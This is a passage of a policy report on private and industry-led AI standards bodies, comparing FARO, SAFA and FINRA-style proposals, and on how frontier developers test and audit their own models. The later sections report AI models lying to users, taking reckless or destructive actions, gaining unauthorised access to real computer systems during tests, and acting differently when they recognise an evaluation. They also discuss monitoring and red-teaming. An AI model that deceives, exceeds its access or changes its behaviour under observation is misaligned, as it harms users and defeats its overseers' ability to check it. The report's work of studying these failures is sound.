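That same month, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks. Rules for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI safety components in products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028. These are delays of sixteen and twelve months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines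 On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

The delay benefited companies that would rather not face the rules. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no proof. Disagreement over a new and difficult subject could explain the delay just as well.

The delay was also a political choice. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It also said it valued the consensus that standards bodies produce. The EU had relied on a private committee for the details, and it found it easier to postpone the law than to replace the committee's work.

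### The faster route through consortia

Whoever supplies the first text has an advantage, even in a formal committee. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions and those who already have a policy "can set the frame". In an industry consortium, a company can arrive with a finished specification that its customers already use.

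The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting an AI model to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Anthropic wrote and published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anyone can propose a change, but the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. Anthropic kept the existing maintainers when it transferred the project, and the foundation's board controls matters such as budgets. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members in February, including American Express and Huawei, and its members now include government organisations.

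No law requires MCP, but a software company that wants AI agents to use its product has a strong commercial reason to support the format they use. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) calls a design that spreads this way a de facto standard and gives Nvidia's CUDA software for AI chips as an example. Anthropic has since given up sole ownership of MCP, but it made the basic design choices before anyone else had a vote.

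Frontier developers joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) at a much later stage. The coalition publishes a format for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to an image, video or audio file. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded it in 2021, and the first version of the format drew on earlier projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Google and OpenAI joined the steering committee in 2024, which gave them a say in changes. The C2PA format is closer to having legal force than MCP. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. The statute doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA is the obvious candidate. An EU duty to mark AI-generated content, which applies from 2 December 2026 according to Mondaq's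 *EU AI Act News*, has also created demand for such formats.

The Frontier Model Forum does the work closest to the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. In 2025 it published technical reports on setting risk thresholds, testing for dangerous capabilities, choosing safeguards and using third-party assessors. The forum writes these reports with experts from its member companies, and outsiders have no vote on revisions. No statute names the reports, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. A report by an association of the leading developers is an easy way to show such a consensus, so the companies could satisfy part of the law by citing advice they helped write.

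The newest of these bodies deals with checking compliance. On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation to turn existing international standards into criteria that an assessor can apply to an AI system. Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Launches Appia Foundation To Standardize Assessment Frameworks* describes two layers of specifications, one for requirements and guidance and one for assessment. Members contribute to the specifications, and the founding members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, as well as Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard. Appia hopes to bring academics and governments onto an advisory board, where they could give advice but might not have a vote.

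Appia insists that its specifications are not standards, but says some of the criteria may become standards in time, according to *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving*. In the EU, they could create a presumption of compliance only if a recognised body such as CEN adopted them and the Commission cited the resulting standard. The criteria may take effect sooner through contracts. Armilla, which insures AI risks, is a founding member of Appia, and Dawson (2026) writes in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that it is contributing an underwriting perspective. If insurers begin to price policies by Appia's criteria, companies will have to take the criteria seriously whatever the law requires.

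### Can private bodies settle questions of value?

Mueller and Yoo defend private consensus standards as a "second-best" form of AI governance. The ideal system would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time, for example, and the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare standards with real governments instead of an ideal one, and find four advantages. Competing standards let companies try different approaches and keep the best. The people who know the technology write the standards. Standards can change faster than statutes, and they apply across borders more easily. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards are voluntary, that industry can capture the process and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy, but they think better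 procedures and government support can make these problems acceptable.

The record on speed is mixed. MCP went from one company's release to a shared foundation in 13 months, while EN 18286 took 41 months from the Commission's request to legal force. Mueller and Yoo could fairly answer that JTC 21 is a poor test of their model, which relies on the market to choose among voluntary standards. The presumption of compliance gives one text an official advantage, so companies have more reason to fight over it. Differences between jurisdictions were also a problem. ISO/IEC 42001 was already an international standard, but its concept of risk was incompatible with EU law.

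Hadfield and Clark's objection that standards committees settle questions of value without answering to voters is more basic, because better engineers or a faster committee would not remove it. The AI Act leaves one such question open in Article 9, which requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not say how much risk that is. According to *Standardised bias?*, CEN and CENELEC can either answer such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek agreement among groups whose interests may be impossible to reconcile.

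The Commission's own review criteria make the problem harder because they require standards bodies to leave no room for arbitrary choices while also avoiding interpretation of the law. A committee that sets a figure for "acceptable" risk is interpreting the law, but if it sets none, each company has to choose its own.

How much this matters depends on who is harmed by a bad standard. If MCP works poorly, much of the harm falls on the software companies that use it, and they can switch to something else. Mueller and Yoo's argument is strong in that case. But if a standard allows too much bias in hiring software, it harms job applicants, who did not choose the software and had no seat on the committee. The employer may never notice the problem, so competition between standards gives it little reason to pick a stricter one.

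More seats for civil society would help, but companies would still have far more resources. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields, including AI. The confederation can argue in the working groups but cannot vote on the final text. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to prescribe processes rather than results, which makes results harder to enforce. A company could follow every step for finding and reducing bias and still sell a biased product.

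Hadfield and Clark propose licensed private regulators that would compete to find the best way of meeting a target set by government. The target might be a limit on how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a ban on hiring practices that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. This approach would keep much of what Mueller and Yoo value about private expertise, but legislators would have to decide what is "acceptable" instead of leaving the word undefined.

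## The plan for a standards authority run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) that would have neither a government licence nor independence from the companies it regulates, both of which Hadfield and Clark would require of private regulators. The plan originally included a government supervisor. Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a supervised industry body in April 2026, and Google published a similar plan in June. The companies went ahead without a supervisor after a White House order stalled.

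### How FINRA regulates brokers

Most of these plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Industry fees fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

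Outsiders hold most of the seats on FINRA's board because firms that pay for a regulator might expect to run it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

FINRA can change a minor rule as soon as it publishes the new text. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change in that time. A major rewrite must first go through public comment and get the SEC's approval, a process that often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them.

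FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent bar. A broker who disputes a decision can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A bar is a severe penalty because brokers have no other body to register with.

This system has had serious failures. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, which had not stopped the practice. The SEC later required the predecessor to have more public representation on its board. Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud for years, also headed a member firm, and FINRA created a whistleblower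 office after his arrest.

Critics also complain that FINRA is too secretive, that it has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects, and that people under investigation lack protection against self-incrimination. Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly judged the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost to be worth the risk of industry influence. But the SEC is not neutral, since FINRA does work that the SEC would otherwise have to do.

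An AI version would have perhaps a dozen members. Thomas thinks a supervisor could watch them more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers, but accepts that each member would have far more political influence than a typical brokerage firm.

### From Thomas's proposal to Google's FARO

Thomas's argument for copying FINRA starts from competition. A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for the next one. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for dropping its promise to pause. If every developer had to follow the same rules, none would lose business by being careful.

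In April, Thomas wanted Congress to create a new supervising agency, require large developers to join an industry body, and recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that body. A model that scored above a threshold on a test for biological danger would need further tests before release. The forum could suspend a model released without them and fine its developer, and the agency could sue if the forum did nothing. Thomas noted that the existing forum had no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, which he considered the difference between a supervised body and voluntary self-regulation.

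By July he no longer wanted to give each company a seat on the board, because he worried that this would make the board too large and help individual firms push rules that suited them. He proposed instead that the companies elect a smaller group of industry governors, and that independent governors outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. This would keep out people the industry does not respect, but it would also let the industry block candidates it considers too strict.

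Google adopted the basic structure in June. Its paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, possibly the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. FARO could pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google does not say which group would have the majority.

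Developers of frontier models would become members of FARO. It could at first use 10²⁶ training operations as the cut-off for frontier models, then switch to a test of what a model can do, such as whether it gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Google also hopes that other countries will automatically accept models verified by FARO, an American industry body.

### A model release under FARO

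Suppose a developer's new model is large enough to come under FARO. The developer has already published the safety framework FARO requires, in which it promised to run two rounds of tests for biological danger. The model is also unusually good at hacking, so the developer notifies the government and gives it early access.

The developer then tests the model itself. It is in a hurry and runs only one of the two rounds of tests for biological danger. Before release, it must attest to FARO that it has followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. A manager who doesn't know about the skipped round signs the statement, and the model goes on sale in May.

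In November an outside auditor hired by the developer carries out the annual audit. At this early stage of Google's plan the audit is "procedural", meaning the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework but does not test the model. The auditor works from a predefined set of documents, including the model card, which summarises a model's abilities and test results. The auditor might be able to tell from these documents that the second round never took place.

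The developer can respond before the auditor finalises the report. It can run the missing tests or submit a plan to do so. The auditor then sends the final report to FARO in confidence. By this point, customers have been using the model for six months, and they do not see the report.

Google's protections could keep details of security flaws from attackers, and they let a company correct an auditor's mistakes. But Google does not say whether the final report must include faults the company has since fixed. If it doesn't have to, FARO could receive a clean report and never learn that the company had released a model without running all the promised tests. Google could reduce this risk by requiring auditors to record every original finding, and could publish a summary without the sensitive details.

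The audit's result also depends on what the developer promised, so a company whose framework called for only one round of tests would pass. Google wants auditors to examine the models themselves once FARO has adopted common standards, but it sets no date and does not list the penalties for failing an audit. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for a supervised body.

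### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled White House order

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would check frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

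Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the review process in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process was shown to work, they would have to complete it before releasing a model in the United States. The hypothetical developer's missing tests would matter less because the body would run its own before release.

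Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan. Thomas considered the SEC an imperfect choice because, despite its long experience supervising industry bodies, it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge a model's cyber or biological dangers.

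According to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the White House then drafted an executive order to create such a body, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li's (李) Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, an American technology news site, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

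If this account is right, the companies had wanted federal oversight that the administration was unable or unwilling to supply, so they did not push out a willing regulator. The White House's request was not delegation either, because nothing in the account suggests that the White House gave the companies any legal powers or kept a right to supervise how they used them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

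Anthropic's own design relied on a government agency. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, proposed what governments should require of frontier developers (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the main duties. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, and the agency could block risky models.

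Unlike FARO's auditors, these evaluators would publish their reviews, as Anthropic explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In the imaginary release above, outsiders could then have read about the missing tests, unless the evaluator had removed that part of the review to protect sensitive information.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of the same name alongside the framework. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

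His next major policy essay gave more of the work to companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its own employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei still wanted legislation but thought it would take too long, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

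In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but it also has the most to gain from a rule that makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

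Anthropic turned its June ideas into a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe. The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53, and covers only catastrophes caused by cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that escape human control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

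By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, which Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) summarises:

- compulsory risk assessments, including for models that a company uses only internally
- independent audits by the government or licensed firms
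- embedded evaluators, whom the government might regulate on the model of bank supervision
- government power to block models
- power to stop training or release above certain capability thresholds if safety assurances are inadequate, even without an identified immediate danger

The fifth principle is hard to reconcile with the draft bill, which would require the government to show a foreseeable, near-term catastrophe. The two documents also seem to differ on state law. Baker Botts expected the bill to override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes Amodei as opposing broad federal override. Anthropic may have moderated the bill to win votes, or Amodei's views may have changed since the company drafted it.

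OpenAI also wanted a public body. According to Thomas, its June paper argued for building on the expertise of CAISI, the US government's main testing unit. In September the company asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, called at the UN Security Council for national and international standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also wanted the government to set up a regulator.

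### SAFA and its missing supervisor

All three companies were therefore asking for government oversight while planning a standards body that the government would not oversee. Their talks began before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

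SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out what the developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted SAFA to add tests. However, the two bodies' roles remained unclear.

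The group had discussed possible leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Li also names Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser and describes him as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to CAISI. Christiano knows the subject well, but a board member of the OpenAI Foundation would have a conflict of interest when SAFA discussed OpenAI's models. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

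SAFA appears to have remained a plan in early December. One news aggregator claimed that it had launched, but no known announcement from the three companies supports this. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were still calling for common standards for superintelligence. Portfolio also reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thought no regulatory body with enough technical expertise existed yet. The companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on policing themselves, and the main bills in Congress had not become law by late November, according to Tam, in *United States*.

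The table compares FINRA with the three proposed bodies.

| | FINRA | Google's FARO | Hassabis's body | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Industry fees | Industry | Industry; details unsettled | Not announced |
| **Board** | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent and industry directors; majority not specified | Would include eminent scientists; balance unsettled | Not announced |
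| **Membership** | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Developers of frontier models | Voluntary at first, then required for US release | Three founding companies; wider membership undecided |
| **Tests** | Staff examine firms | Developers test models; auditors check procedures, and later the models | The body reviews models up to 30 days before release | Supports outside tests; may run its own |
| **Publication** | Rules and disciplinary decisions | Developers' safety frameworks; audit reports stay confidential | Treatment of sensitive findings unsettled | Incident-reporting rules planned; policy on test results not announced |
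| **Sanctions** | Fines, repayment, suspension, bars | Enforceable standards; penalties not specified | Could keep a model off the US market once review is compulsory | Not set out |
| **Government veto** | The SEC can reject or change rules | Yes, through a supervising agency | Federal supervision; extent of veto unsettled | None planned |

On the five-step scale, SAFA would start at the third step, since it would write standards and certify auditors but could not make other companies comply. It would reach the fourth if a government or large customers began to require its approval. That could happen without a new law, for example if a federal department decided to buy only models that had passed SAFA's tests.

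### Self-regulation without sanctions

A study of the chemical industry gives some idea of what to expect from a voluntary body that cannot punish its members. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Later that decade the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted the Responsible Care programme. Member companies had to accept its principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but in its early years the programme had no real penalties for those that fell short.

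In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the programme with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. Large plants tend to emit more, so they compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

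King and Lenox found that companies with worse records than others in their line of business were more likely to join. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the changes that were supposed to earn it.

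The companies chose whether to join, so membership may not have caused the slower improvement. The study also measured emissions, not accidents. Unlike Responsible Care, SAFA would have only a few members at first. They could watch each other closely, so a developer that broke its promises might be easier to spot than one polluter among hundreds.

But King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required chemical plants to report emissions. Christie and Schultz found the Nasdaq pricing pattern in market data that the dealers could not keep private. Outsiders would find it much harder to check an AI body whose audit reports were confidential. If SAFA published comparable test results and incident counts for every member, researchers could at least see whether membership made any difference.

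### Speed, expertise and five design problems

The strongest arguments for an industry body are speed and expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs around $1 million a year, far more than a government agency can normally pay. An industry-funded body could hire such engineers and borrow staff from developers to help draft technical rules. It could also replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress. Thomas admits that lawmakers could give an agency the same freedoms, but he argues that they have never done so. They have, he says, repeatedly created supervised industry bodies for finance, energy and other fields.

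Thomas argues for a body with compulsory membership and a government supervisor, and that argument gives much less support to SAFA, which could not make Meta join. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. SAFA's members would still face the competitive pressure that Thomas wanted to remove, because a large competitor could ignore their rules.

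Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also accept that a FINRA-style body could work, but identify five problems its designers would have to solve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, and Duffy directs an AI programme at the Council on Foreign Relations.

On independence, Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way companies paid the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors helps, but those governors may develop conflicts of interest and drift away from the public's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore bar AI companies from funding any work to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies could instead pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of public-interest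 work carried out the evaluations.

Nguyen and colleagues disagree with Thomas mainly about the developers' role in writing the rules. Thomas wants developers to help write them because they know the technology best, and he relies on independent governors and the supervisor to keep them honest. Nguyen and colleagues think the industry can contribute engineers and tools without controlling the standards. Their approach protects better against self-serving rules, but someone else must pay for the standards, and they don't identify a source of money large enough to compete with the salaries developers pay. SAFA, as reported, has neither Thomas's supervisor nor the separation of funds that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

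The developers could help immediately with access to their models. Evaluators currently see models at each company's discretion, usually for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to guarantee access and funding together for several years, including access to models used only internally. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could sign such agreements for SAFA without waiting for a law. A short agreement would be much less useful, since a company could decline to renew it after an unfavourable result.

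Wide access also creates a security problem. A body that holds unreleased models from every leading developer would be a very attractive target for foreign spies, and its tests could uncover abilities that are themselves military secrets. Nguyen and colleagues want the government to settle the rules for handling such discoveries before the first one occurs. They suggest publishing general ratings, giving detailed findings to the developer and classifying only the most dangerous technical information. Google's plan goes much further and would keep the whole audit report confidential.

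Measurement may be the hardest problem, because the science is immature and models change after testing. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one date, and would describe early results as provisional. Their approach supports Google's decision to begin with audits of procedure, but it doesn't support letting each company write the procedure that the auditor checks.

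Nguyen and colleagues also worry that European and Asian governments may not accept a body funded by American companies as legitimate, especially if it ignores privacy, jobs and inequality. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. The reported plans for SAFA include no such seats, though its board is still undecided. California has shown little interest in leaving the basic rules to industry. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

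### Open-model developers and small firms

Smaller companies worry instead that the largest developers will write rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made this objection to Anthropic's draft bill and called it regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. He said the stricter duties would begin at about a hundredth of the computing power needed for today's frontier models. In his reading, a developer modifying a model would also have to count the computing power someone else had used to train the original. A startup that made small changes to a large open model could then face compulsory audits, embedded inspectors and the risk of a court shutting its product down.

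Amodei replies that the rules he supports would apply only or mainly to companies at the frontier. Anthropic's June framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the bill keeps both the model-size test and the financial test, most startups would be exempt whatever the computing threshold. Sacks's concern would be much more serious if Congress removed the financial test.

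Thomas thinks compliance costs would do little to keep out new competitors, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train. This argument is persuasive for a company that trains its own model from scratch, but not for a hospital or software firm that adapts an open one. Under his July plan, companies that deploy open models would follow the government supervisor's rules but have no part in the industry body. They would still help pay for that body, because Thomas would charge companies that supply computing power and expects them to pass the cost on to all their customers.

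He suggests that the supervisor could help these companies by testing open models at public expense and keeping a register of those that pass, so that each user would not have to repeat the tests. A company using a registered model would then have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous.

SAFA's founders expect to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of evaluations, according to Li. This spares those developers the cost for now, but they could come under SAFA's standards later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then face rules they had no part in writing. Thomas would have the government supervisor update the capability threshold, because established companies have an interest in setting it to their own advantage. Without a supervisor, SAFA would set the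 threshold itself.

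## Developers auditing themselves and one another

Until SAFA or something like it opens, developers do most of the testing of new models themselves. In 2025 they also began testing each other's models. Self-tests are first-party audits. A test by a rival is closest to a second-party audit, although second-party auditors are usually customers rather than competitors.

### From a list of risks to a release

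Before a release, a developer chooses which dangers to test for, runs the tests, compares the results with its thresholds, writes up the findings and decides whether to go ahead. Anthropic's Mythos models, its most capable line, are a useful example because the company has published a lot about them.

Developers take the list of dangers they test for largely from their own safety frameworks. They report the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the dangers named in its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. It also covers the model's hacking skills, its welfare and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

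AI does much of the testing. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of that card, Anthropic's main alignment test ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. In tests of this type, one Claude model invents a situation and plays the people in it, and a Claude model also scores the tested model's behavior.

The company designs the tests, runs them and judges the results, and this matters most when it compares a score with a threshold. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without the usual refusals could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range for the company's second threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to measure further improvement and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons make sense, but the test already used simulated people when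 Anthropic chose it, and an outside examiner might have asked for a better test before accepting a release.

Sometimes nobody outside the company knows what score would have counted as a failure. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked experts to grade biology reports that teams had written with the model's help. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agrees with the decision but criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what higher number would have changed it.

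A risk report goes further than a system card by arguing that the remaining danger is acceptable. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, describes how a misaligned model might cause harm, then sets out evidence from training, from earlier models and from tests of abilities such as keeping secrets. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its staff had red-teamed, or deliberately attacked, only one key component of its monitoring system. The company deserves credit for the correction, but outsiders would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

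The last step is deciding whether to release the model, and developers sometimes decide not to. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own tests showed that the model was adept at lying to users. This is the best recent evidence that a developer's own tests can lead it to cancel a product. However, cancelling this one was fairly cheap, because OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier the same month.

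Self-tests can also reveal a fault without showing how serious it is. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that it behaved about as well as an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and better than other developers' models. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In July, the model took such action against a real software developer during a British government test.

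One reason for the gap may be that models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Anthropic's own analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic published these figures but gave little indication of whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, thinks other developers' assessments often have worse problems than Anthropic's. Redwood is unsure whether today's methods alone could reliably catch a misaligned model a year from now.

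### What an internal audit team could add

Banks and listed companies routinely have internal audit teams, which partly address the problem of staff assessing their own work. These teams belong to the company but report directly to the board, so the managers they examine cannot set findings aside without the board knowing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a team might work at an AI developer.

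Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Model audits test dangerous abilities most directly, but they need scarce specialists, slow releases down and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round safeguards. Audits of surrounding systems check, for example, whether the company's logs would record somebody copying an unreleased model. Audits of decision-making check whether the safety committee can actually stop a release, and who can overrule it. These last two kinds are cheaper and their results stay valid longer. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that anyone now provides audits this broad at frontier developers, where outside checks concentrate on the models.

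Auditors who can read code, logs and raw test results reach firmer conclusions than those who see only written policies, but every extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each needs to see. They also suggest auditing different things at different intervals. Audits are usually annual in other industries, but major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a company might release three between annual audits.

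Such a team could examine controls like Anthropic's search for incidents in its own records. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files to share with METR, and then found a fourth case from January. Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An internal auditor could have asked in July whether the search covered every test with internet access.

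The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a reason to set up such teams, though it doesn't require them. Signatories must assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board. Like the procedural audits in Google's FARO plan, an internal audit team could catch staff ignoring a limit but not a board that had approved a lenient one.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

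In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used the other's ordinary developer API, with some outer safety filters relaxed so that the tests could run. All the models were already on the market, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

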